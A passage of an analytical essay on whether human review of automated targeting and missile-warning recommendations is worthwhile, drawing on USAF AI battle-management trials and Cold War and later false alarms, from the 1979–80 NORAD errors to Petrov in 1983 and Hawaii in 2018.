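The share of wrong recommendations depends as much on how likely an attack is as on the software. In peacetime almost any recommendation to fire is a mistake, so the sensible rule is to hold fire unless there is strong separate evidence of an attack. During a heavy raid nearly all recommendations may be right, and the same reviewer would then block more good shots than bad ones. Review is most useful between these extremes, in a tense period when both missiles and airliners are in the air.

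Delay can matter more than the reviewer's mistakes. In the earlier case, the defence loses its second shot if the decision is slow, and its chance of stopping the missile falls from 80% to 55%. Every right shot that the reviewer approves then loses about 31% of its value (25/80). Adding this to the loss from blocked shots raises the break-even point from 6.7% to 33% if both kinds of error are weighted equally. A fairly poor review can still be useful if it fits within the slack, but one that overruns has to catch many errors to be worthwhile.

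### Better machines and the case for checking them

Recent US Air Force trials called DASH give some idea of how quickly *p* can change. They compare people planning attacks with AI tools that propose plans for them. In the July 2025 round, the machines were about as accurate as people, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), and one algorithm gave valid recommendations 70% of the time. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude of the Space Force said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took about eight seconds, compared with 16 minutes for operators. But some of its options were unworkable. For example, it could choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. Claude wanted a person to keep checking.

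Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) reports that in the next round, in September 2025, 97% of the best tool's plans were valid. People took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48% of their plans were valid. The contest somewhat favoured the software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under stress, and that the winning company had reformatted all the briefing data for its software.

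These were strike plans, not interceptions, but the same arithmetic applies. With 30% of recommendations wrong, a reviewer who blocks 70% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones is clearly worth having if a wrong shot and a blocked right one do equal harm. With 3% wrong, the review is worthwhile only if a wrong shot does at least 2.3 times as much harm as a blocked right one. As machines improve, the case for a human check depends more on how severe the remaining errors are and less on how common they are. The case is still strong for a defence that might hit an airliner.

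People who wrote poor plans could still be good reviewers, because noticing that a heat-seeking weapon is no use under cloud is much easier than writing a whole plan in 19 minutes. The number of solutions to review may be the greater obstacle. In the July trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, and one person spending ten seconds on each would need nearly 17 hours to check 6,000.

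### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who sees only the machine's conclusion can do little except decide whether to trust it. To catch an error, the reviewer needs information that the same fault hasn't corrupted, such as a record of the aircraft's height over time (which the Vincennes' large displays left out), a check on whether the friend-or-foe equipment is working, or a call to the nearest airport. Forming a judgement before seeing the machine's, as the cadets did, also helps, though ten seconds may allow only one look.

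More explanation is not always better. In the Israeli experiments, it made people trust the machine as much as a human source, which is an improvement only if the machine is reliable enough to justify that trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs push people to verify the output independently. Kahn and colleagues also warn that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust.

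Training has to include cases in which the machine is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this one of its conditions for real oversight, and Hawley criticises Patriot drills on much the same grounds. Airport security services go further and insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that their screeners check. An air-defence unit could similarly insert false tracks and wrong labels into simulator watches. This would keep crews alert and measure the share of wrong shots and the share of right shots they stop, both of which are needed to tell which row of the table a crew belongs in.

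Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that they must know they may override the machine, and that overriding it must not hurt their careers when their superiors judge them on throughput. In missile defence, the pressure comes less from throughput than from the fear of letting a missile through. An operator who expects a court martial for one missed missile but leniency for a mistaken shot will approve nearly every shot, whatever the display shows.

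All of this takes time. The untrained aircrew needed almost eight seconds to make a simple spatial judgement with no one to consult. A reviewer who has to read a height twice, ask a question and wait for the reply will need perhaps 30 seconds, so whether a defence can have a real review depends largely on the slack calculated earlier.

### Approval in name only

Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who call for a human in the loop probably have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a false alarm in 1983. Many reviewers have less information and less time than Petrov did, and their approval may be little more than a button press between the machine's decision and the shot.

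Some critics think that a review lasting only seconds is worse than openly letting the machine decide. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, cites reports that officers approved each target within seconds when using Lavender, a system that Israel used to list suspected militants in Gaza. It says that the officers were "laundering algorithmic decisions with a veneer of authorization". Kahn and colleagues think that these reports were probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

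That correction supports the critics' broader point. If the decision that mattered was where to set the threshold, a senior officer made it in advance, and the approval at the console draws attention away from that officer. When something goes wrong, the commander can blame the operator, who can blame the machine. The Australian Army Research Centre article also describes the worry that people who can blame a machine will take less care. Planners, too, may set looser firing conditions because they count on a human check that barely exists.

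Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed security and AI specialists for *Signals in the Noise* and found that people review an AI system's output less critically as it proves useful, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. A unit that began with a real review could have only a nominal one three years later, with no change to its written procedure.

Defenders of the veto reply that even a hurried person can stop a gross error. Almost anyone would question a missile that appears to take off from an airport at the scheduled time of a passenger flight, or a raid of a hundred missiles from a country that has ten. The last row of the table supports them. A reviewer who catches only a fifth of the wrong shots can be worth having when as few as 2.4% of recommendations are wrong, provided the reviewer almost never blocks a correct shot and doesn't delay firing.

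This is a good argument for keeping the veto, but not for pretending that the person who holds it made the decision. A navy could state that its ships fire under conditions set by a named commander, and that the operator may stop them from firing. The operator would then be on the loop, and the commander would be responsible for the conditions.

If the operator freezes or runs out of time, a system with a human in the loop holds fire, while one with a human on the loop shoots. Firing is probably the better default against a fast sea-skimming missile in open ocean during a war, but probably the worse one near a civil air route, even for the same ship and crew.

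## What happened in the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980?

Nuclear warning crews have minutes to respond, compared with the seconds a ship's crew may have, but acting on a false nuclear alarm could kill millions of people. Between October 1979 and June 1980, American sensors or computers wrongly indicated a missile attack at least six times, and declassified memos show how people used the minutes they had. They had to decide whether to tell the country's leaders that an attack was under way, and how far to prepare the nuclear forces for one. They did not have to decide whether to fire an interceptor, because the United States had closed its only missile defence site in 1976.

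### Three levels of conference call

Four command posts judged each warning together. They were NORAD in Colorado, the Pentagon's command centre, an alternate centre in Maryland, and the headquarters in Nebraska of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and ICBMs. Two senators investigated the alarms in 1980. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe three levels of conference call:

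- In a missile display conference, the duty officers at the four posts compared their data until NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat.
- A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started steps to help forces survive an attack.
- A missile attack conference brought in the President. Nobody had ever convened one.

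The command posts held 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979, about four a day, and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, about twelve a day. These dealt with matters such as harmless heat sources and changes to the sensors. Another 78 conferences in 1979, and 69 in the first half of 1980, concerned possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater count only four threat assessment conferences in those 18 months, about one for every 37 conferences on possible threats.

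In June 1978 the Pentagon had already convened one such call, a seven-minute threat assessment conference, because of a computer mistake at a radar known as PARCS. It was the third that year, according to Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*. PARCS should have been one of the last sensors to detect an attack, so a warning that began there was unlikely to be real.

The satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for missiles launched from submarines, sent their data directly to all four command posts. Other sensors sent data only to NORAD, whose computers processed it and passed on the results. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's account of an attack with the satellite data.

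### The radar in Oregon

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Col. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A West Coast radar had indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that it was chilling to hear NORAD repeatedly vouch for its data while he wondered how to use the "four or five minutes" left.

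The rules called for the duty officer to open a higher-level call with Brzezinski, the Defense Secretary and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered this but held off, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom thought the data would have been too uncertain for Brzezinski and the President to make a confident decision.

Hart and Goldwater attribute the alarm to the Mount Hebo radar in Oregon, which had picked up a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. They are probably right, since they wrote a year later, but two days after the alarm Odom reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that further investigation had made a falling Soviet object look less likely. The radar's software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles.

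### Test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter that a simulated attack had entered the live warning system, which passed it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain (memo forwarded to Brzezinski in Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). NORAD's staff did not immediately recognise the attack as false and began the procedures for a real raid, while the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference.

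Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the apparent attack did not match the data directly from the sensors. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies at about the same time. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had detected no submarine missiles either, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 approaching. According to Brown, the conference conclusively judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

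The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, gives a more worrying account. When announcing a later release of documents, it stated that NORAD had concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", with 1,400 missiles on the screens. That conflicts with Brown's memo and with what NORAD's briefers told Senator Hart in December 1979. The briefers said that almost from the outset they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false.

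The conflict between the two accounts remains unresolved. Brown and NORAD both had reasons to present the episode favourably, but their accounts could both be true if the Pentagon and SAC had already rejected the warning while NORAD was still reporting an attack. In that case, NORAD, which was responsible for judging the warning, judged it wrongly, and the safeguard was that other command posts had their own sensor data.

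Accounts also differ on which forces reacted. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown wrote to Carter in a memo that nobody activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. The memo is the better evidence because Brown wrote it within two weeks of the alarm, for a President who could check it. Nobody disputes that NORAD launched fighters (ten, according to the Archive) or that the President's emergency command plane took off without him.

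Early press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the government built a separate test site for $16 million.

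The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter in a message that Secretary of State Vance (1979) passed on. Brezhnev wrote that such errors must be excluded, "not 99 but all 100 per cent". Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the worry reasonable. In a State Department memo (1979), he suggested that Americans would also be concerned if a Soviet false alarm had sent up a dozen planes. He added that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that officials were complacent about them.

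### Brzezinski's night call

The best-known story about these alarms appears in the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, a White House aide who later ran the CIA. Gates had heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and Brzezinski asked him to confirm the attack and to check that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski let his wife sleep, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that no other warning system had detected a launch.

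The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to 9 November 1979, and Gates does attribute it to mistaken exercise tapes. The date is doubtful, though. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), a summary of a press report, places the November alarm in the morning. Morning could conceivably mean three o'clock, but the same officials said the alarm had not seemed urgent enough to notify top officials.

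The alarm of 3 June 1980 fits the story better. It began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and SAC's crews did start their engines. Odom was listening that night and called it "eerie". The screens showed 200 missiles and later 2,020, close to the numbers in the story. Brzezinski or Gates may have confused the cause of the November alarm with that of the June one. No contemporary record of the three calls has become public, so June is only the more likely date.

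### Real missiles, wrong destination

On the evening of 14 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Hart and Goldwater list the launch under 15 March and count four missiles. According to early tracking, one missile's possible targets included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m., and the President's command plane began to taxi two minutes later, as the threat assessment conference opened. The conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, thought the officers might have avoided the conference, but that convening it was prudent.

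### A circuit that wrote the number 2

The next three alarms came from one fault. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These test messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In May 1980 a 46-cent circuit began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random. The circuit was in a multiplexer, a small computer that turned NORAD's results into outgoing messages.

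On 28 May, SAC's screens showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the alternate command centre showed a different number. Nobody took any action beyond starting a technical investigation.

The alarm on 3 June lasted more than half an hour. The timeline below combines Hart and Goldwater's account, Brown's memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and Budura's NORAD chronology, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980).

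| Time after first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screens show two missiles launched from submarines |
| 18 seconds | The number has risen, and soon reaches 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders its crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screens show 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screens show 200 submarine missiles |
| About 13 minutes | The Pentagon convenes a missile display conference |
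| About 25 minutes | The Pentagon moves up to a threat assessment conference |
| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

SAC's crews did not taxi or take off, and their commander soon told them to shut down their engines but stay aboard. According to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown, the President's command plane did taxi into position. By then the submarine-launched missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, and an officer told the plane's crew to hold.

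Officers at all four posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars showed nothing, and the false numbers appeared only in data that NORAD had processed. The numbers also changed in ways they would not in a real attack, and different posts were shown different attacks at the same time. At one point the Pentagon's screens showed that 220 ICBMs had already landed, although nothing had exploded.

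NORAD's staff never saw the false missiles because their own screens received data by another route. When SAC called to ask about the attack, they could only answer that they had no sign of one.

The Pentagon's duty officer convened the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident, by making sure that everyone knew there was no attack. But standing procedures for such a conference also required Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post, a plane called Blue Eagle, for takeoff. NORAD's commander then confirmed that there was no threat, but Blue Eagle took off anyway and stayed up for several hours. Two minutes into the conference, Atlantic Command had added to the confusion by wrongly reporting signs of submarine missiles.

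### Why the June fix failed

After 3 June, NORAD installed a software trap meant to detect the fault and stop false data from going out. It also put its computers back into that night's configuration to reproduce the error and find its source. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the trap did not catch it immediately. SAC's screens showed 2,000 ICBMs, and SAC again sent crews to start their engines.

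Brown told Carter that the software had not immediately identified the error, but did not explain why. One likely reason is that the fault changed different digits at different times, so software checking for the 3 June error could miss a new version of it. The data were also correct when they left NORAD's main computer, so a check at that stage would have found nothing wrong.

NORAD later added checks that compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it. It also used a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a number from the message's contents and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the numbers differ, the message has changed on the way. This kind of check can detect a fault even if nobody predicted what form it would take.

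People handled the alarm faster the second time. After 3 June the command posts had kept a telephone line open between them so they could identify a false display by voice. The Pentagon convened a display conference after two minutes, NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the data, and the conference ended about two minutes later. SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false display. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists this as a fifth threat assessment conference. That is probably a mistake, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the day of the alarm, reports that officers kept the alarm below that level.

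NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. Investigators blamed the circuit, but Brown wrote to Carter in July that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

### New rules for moving forces

SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers and tankers at any indication of attack. On 12 and 27 June the Joint Chiefs ordered commanders not to move their forces or raise their readiness in response to computer-generated warnings unless data directly from the sensors confirmed the threat. Budura lists two tests for SAC: medium or high confidence from NORAD, and data directly from the satellites or the Pave Paws radars. Hart and Goldwater write that SAC now had to compare the two sources "under most conditions".

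An officer could compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's results in seconds because, as Brown noted, both appeared on the same boards. This new check would have prevented both of SAC's June alerts. It would have helped less in October, when the error began in a radar, or in March, when the missiles were real.

NORAD also changed its test messages so they no longer looked like attack warnings, and gave its staff a display of outgoing messages. According to the GAO, its commander now had to release every outgoing warning. This human approval would delay a real warning if the commander took long to decide.

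Brown also worried about that opposite error. He told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed an air of confusion after officers had decided the data were wrong. They asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data.

The senators still concluded that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. GAO auditors testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The record supports the senators on retaliation, since nobody convened the conference that would have brought in the President. The auditors' description is fair if "reactions" includes starting bombers' engines and launching a command plane after the alarm was over. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom wanted to reduce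 dependence on fast warning so that the President could respond later than "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

### What an automatic response would have done

The result would have depended on which data triggered the system. The table compares three possible triggers: a report of an attack from NORAD's computers, a report from any single sensor, and matching reports from satellites and radar.

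| Alarm | Error | NORAD's computers report an attack | One sensor reports an attack | Satellites and radar agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | Radar probably mistook a falling rocket body for a missile | Responds | Responds | Does not respond |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack in the live system | Responds | Does not respond | Does not respond |
| 14 March 1980 | Real missiles, wrong range of targets | Responds | Responds | Might respond |
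| 28 May 1980 | Faulty circuit | Responds if it acts within six seconds | Does not respond | Does not respond |
| 3 June 1980 | Faulty circuit | Responds | Does not respond | Does not respond |
| 6 June 1980 | Faulty circuit | Responds | Does not respond | Does not respond |

The danger of an automatic response also depends on what the response is. On 3 June, a system that automatically started the bombers' engines would have done much the same as SAC's controller did, perhaps a minute sooner. If it had then launched the bombers, commanders could have recalled them, but if it had fired ICBMs, nobody could have stopped them. The officers on the call would have established that there was no attack while the missiles were on their way to the Soviet Union.

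A delay alone would not have been enough. In October, waiting helped because the radar had predicted an impact at a particular time, and that time passed without one. In June, the false missiles kept returning for half an hour, so the same screen might still have shown an attack after a ten-minute wait. The officers were right because they compared that screen with the sensors. A computer could have made the same comparison, and would probably have been faster for the four alarms that began inside NORAD's equipment.

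People were more useful when the rules did not fit the case. The duty officer in October, for example, was supposed to escalate but chose not to. However, people also followed rules that no longer made sense, as when Blue Eagle took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

The March launches would have been the hardest case for any of these rules. Satellites and radar can confirm that a missile is real before anyone knows where it will land. The political scientist Scott Sagan has warned that a false alarm could coincide with a Soviet missile test. If the Kuril launches had taken place during the June alarm, the satellites would have shown real missiles while NORAD's messages reported 200. The officers would then have had only a submarine missile's short flight time to work out that the two reports were unrelated.

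## Did human judgement stop the false alarms of 1983 and 1995 from becoming attacks?

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites set off the best-known false alarm of the Cold War. A computer at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow, reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He was certainly right, but the evidence that he prevented a nuclear war, as many people believe, is much weaker.

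### Sunlight over Montana

The satellites belonged to a system called Oko ("eye"), which the Soviet military had accepted for service in December 1982. Seven were working in September 1983, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). Each followed a long, narrow 12-hour orbit between 1,200 km and about 32,000 km above the Earth. They took turns watching the American missile fields from the highest part of the orbit, above northern Europe.

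From there a satellite sees the United States at the edge of the Earth's disc. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain why the designers wanted this view. A rising missile soon stands out against black space. The sensors probably also detected only infrared wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb, so sunlight reflected from the ground or low cloud would mostly be absorbed on its long path through the lower air. The same air hides a missile until it is at least 10 km up, so the designers gave up roughly the first minute of warning in return for fewer false alarms.

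That night, the missile field at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lay on a straight line between the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, and the sun. Any high clouds over Malmstrom were above most of the absorbing air, and at that angle they could reflect sunlight like mirrors. As different clouds caught the light, the computer would have reported one launch after another. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* suggests that this may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service.

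Forden and colleagues offer this as a guess, but it fits what little the Soviet side disclosed. An official commission reportedly blamed software that had misread the signal in difficult lighting. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same fields from a second angle, a sensible way to avoid being misled by reflections.

### What Petrov knew

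Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that a siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalls that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The system reported a second launch a minute later. After the fifth, the alert had changed from "launch" to "missile strike". His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault.

Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the computer. His training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles, so starting a war with five made no sense to him. The system was new, and he had spent weeks debugging its main computer. Operators who could see the satellite's picture had not seen a missile. According to *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022), a study by the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, the computer's top confidence rating also bothered him, because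 he thought the system should not have been able to reach it in those conditions.

Petrov also cited the lack of confirmation from radar, but this was a poor reason. Soviet radars could detect a missile at most about 15 minutes before impact, which was halfway through its 30-minute flight. Petrov told the Russian news agency TASS that he reported the false alarm after two minutes, and in other accounts he had up to five. The radars would have shown nothing that early even in a real attack.

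The small number of missiles was a much better reason to doubt the alarm, though engineers could have programmed a computer to consider it. It would have been harder to program a computer to judge that its designers had rushed it into service.

Podvig says there is virtually no documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents. In the 1990s, the public learned of the 1983 alarm from Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile defence and warning forces. Most of what people know about Petrov's thinking comes from interviews he gave years later.

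| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The satellite system falsely reported missile launches | Votintsev, Petrov and a semi-official Russian history, which dates the alarm to July |
| Petrov reported the alarm as false | Votintsev and Petrov |
| A commission blamed the software | Votintsev |
| Sunlight on high clouds caused the error | Outside analysis, consistent with the commission's finding |
| The computer gave its highest reliability rating | Petrov |
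| Petrov doubted that an attack would involve only five missiles | Petrov |
| The lack of a visible missile influenced him | Petrov, whose accounts varied |

*The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), published by PIR Center, a Moscow research institute, points out the variation in the last row. In some interviews Petrov said he was forbidden to use what the monitor operators told him, while in others he said it helped him decide. The article is openly hostile to his fame and relies heavily on one retired general, but the inconsistency is a fair point. Chatham House writes that other Oko satellites had confirmed the launches, which is puzzling because a reflection visible from one position should not have fooled satellites elsewhere.

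### If he had confirmed the alarm

Petrov probably could not have kept the alarm to himself. Podvig thinks the computer automatically sent it to the command centre of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces above it, and the General Staff. Petrov's report would then have assessed an alarm that his superiors already had.

If Petrov had reported the 1983 alarm as real, the General Staff's duty officer could have set up a conference with the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and the senior military. Podvig thinks they would at most have issued a preliminary command, which would have activated the channels for a launch order without launching anything. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Radars should have detected a real attack coming over the horizon long before any warhead was due to land, and they would have detected nothing. "Nobody would've pressed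 the button," Podvig told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*.

In two earlier Soviet false alarms, nobody started the retaliation procedure. In January 1978, the commander of a radar unit in the Soviet Far East was showing the system to a visiting party official and ran its combat computer in training mode without telling headquarters. The data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the missiles were supposed to land. In March 1979, the system identified the track of an American missile, used for calibration, as a real attack.

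Those alarms came in calmer years. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command, believed that Soviet leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide in 1983 would have retaliated. Chatham House also thinks the alarm could "very easily" have led to nuclear war, but its study says that the Soviet Union planned to launch under attack, not on warning. If so, Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions before launching, and there were none.

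Podvig has the better argument about retaliation, although it depends on leaders following their procedures in a crisis that none of them had faced. A more realistic danger was that Soviet forces would prepare for war and American forces would respond. Something close to this happened six weeks later, during the NATO nuclear exercise Able Archer 83. Lt. Gen. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed unusual Soviet preparations and advised against raising the American alert level. This was a good decision, but he made it partly because he lacked full knowledge of the Soviet alert. He later wrote that with that knowledge he would have been "uncertain what advice I would have given".

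### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It flew towards the North Pole, reaching a height of about 1,500 km, and passed through the view of a Russian warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula.

Norway's foreign ministry told Russia and other neighbours about the launch in a letter on 21 December, giving the launch site, the areas where parts might fall and a window of 15 January to 10 February. The letter probably never reached the radar crews. Chatham House reports one claim that the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass it to the military, and another that it got lost in the post. An unnamed Russian general said the letter had asked Russia to notify seafarers, so officials notified no one else.

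Andøya often launched research rockets, but this one was much larger than its predecessors. Forden and colleagues worked out how it would have looked on radar. The first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect. The spent third stage then coasted into view behind the fourth, much as the discarded first stage of an American Trident submarine missile would trail the rest of the missile. The nose cone also came off at about the same height and speed as a Trident's would.

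The rocket was heading away from Russia, but it crossed the path that American ICBMs would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion on that path could have blinded Russian radars before a larger attack.

A Trident fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than 10 minutes after the radar first detected it. Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for roughly 10 minutes before ending the alert, which would have taken all the time they had in a real attack. Because there was no attack, the wait did no harm, and the rocket's path became clearer as it climbed. Russian satellites could also confirm that no missiles had left the American ICBM fields, although they could not monitor the oceans for Tridents.

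President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase, called Cheget, connects the president with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, and lets them send the preliminary command.

Opinions differ widely on how dangerous the 1995 rocket launch was. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares Western and Russian accounts. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", while Podvig gave it "3 out of 10".

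In 2000 Podvig and his co-authors wrote that Yeltsin was directly involved in assessing the alarm, but by 2025 Podvig thought that Yeltsin had probably not used the briefcase that day. No disinterested source with inside knowledge had confirmed the story, and there was some evidence that officers had demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the next day.

Yeltsin also had a motive to exaggerate. The Russian newspaper Kommersant suggested at the time that he wanted to remind the West of Russia's nuclear power while its army was struggling in Chechnya. The warning forces had a motive to exaggerate too, because another branch of the military was trying to take them over. The first Russian news report claimed that missile defences had shot the rocket down, but Russia had no such defences in the area, and the news agency withdrew the story within about an hour.

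If Podvig is right, no leader had to decide under pressure, so the incident can't show how one would. Yeltsin waited, if his story is true, and no account suggests that he sent even the preliminary command.

### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, people in Hawaii received a phone alert saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. No sensor had reported a missile. The Federal Communications Commission, which oversees the American alert system, found that a supervisor at the state's emergency agency had started an unannounced drill with a recorded message. The recording included the word "exercise" but also the phrase "this is not a drill". One officer thought the attack was real, sent the alert and clicked through the software's confirmation prompt.

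The officer could send the alert alone. A call to the military's Pacific Command would have exposed the mistake, and officials established within minutes that there was no missile. But the agency had no message ready for withdrawing an alert, and the correction took 38 minutes to reach people's phones. A North Korean missile would have landed after about 23 minutes. The state would have needed a second person to check the alert before it went out and a faster way to cancel it.

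### Luck or procedure

Chatham House emphasises the luck of who was on duty. Petrov was covering for a sick colleague, and his scientific background may have made him more willing to question the computer. He thought his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have reported the alarm as a real attack.

Podvig gives more credit to the system around Petrov. Soviet officers expected a long crisis before any nuclear war, knew that their equipment was unreliable, and worked under leaders who did not plan to fire on a warning alone. His view is supported by another incident, in the mid-1970s, when a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. The crews at all but one recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it.

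Petrov's scepticism was probably less unusual than he thought. But it would be odd to credit procedure for this, because the officers who judged correctly did not follow it.

People in the same system also made terrible mistakes. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Air Defence Forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people aboard. Ground controllers had mistaken it for an American spy plane. The fighter pilot told them its lights were flashing, but they ordered him to fire anyway. The early-warning army belonged to the same service and worked amid the same suspicion of the United States. An important difference was that a nuclear attack needed many more steps than shooting down an airliner, which a few people could do.

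Extra steps help only if they don't all fail together. If four command centres each independently rejected 90% of false alarms, only one false alarm in 10,000 would get past them all. But if 1% of false alarms were convincing enough to fool every centre, perhaps because a real missile test happened during a crisis, about one in 100 would get through. The real centres were not independent, since the higher ones received Petrov's assessment along with the alarm. His report made it easier for them to reject the alarm, but a mistaken confirmation would have made it harder.

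In 1983, Petrov's judgement helped, but the Soviet plan to wait was probably the stronger protection because it gave other sensors time to contradict the satellites. In 1995, the rocket's path and the satellite data were probably enough to show that Russia was not under attack, and it is unclear how much any senior person's judgement added. Sensor data also showed that most of the American alarms were false, although people had to notice the conflicting data.

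### What the surviving cases leave out

The record contains only false alarms that ended safely and that someone later disclosed. This makes it a poor guide to the chance of disaster. Take the six American alarms of 1979 and 1980 and the four Soviet and Russian ones described above. If each had a probability *p* of leading to a nuclear attack, the probability that all ten would end safely is:

*(1 − p)¹⁰*

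If the risk of an attack is one in 10,000 per alarm, there is a 99.9% chance that ten alarms in a row will end safely. If the risk is one in 100, the chance is still about 90%. The record is therefore almost useless for distinguishing a very safe system from one that would fail once in every hundred such alarms. It is better evidence against a risk of one in ten, because all ten alarms would then end safely only 35% of the time.

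American officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America in 1979 and the first half of 1980, which gives a larger sample of alarms. If each had carried a one in 100 risk of leading to an attack, the chance of all of them ending safely would have been only 23%. But most were probably much less serious than the famous alarms, so they provide little evidence of how people handle a convincing one.

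The historical record could also be misleading, because if a false alarm had caused an all-out nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. Surviving historians would find a reassuring record even if such a war had been very likely. The record still has some value, because many possible nuclear wars would leave survivors, and no such war has happened.

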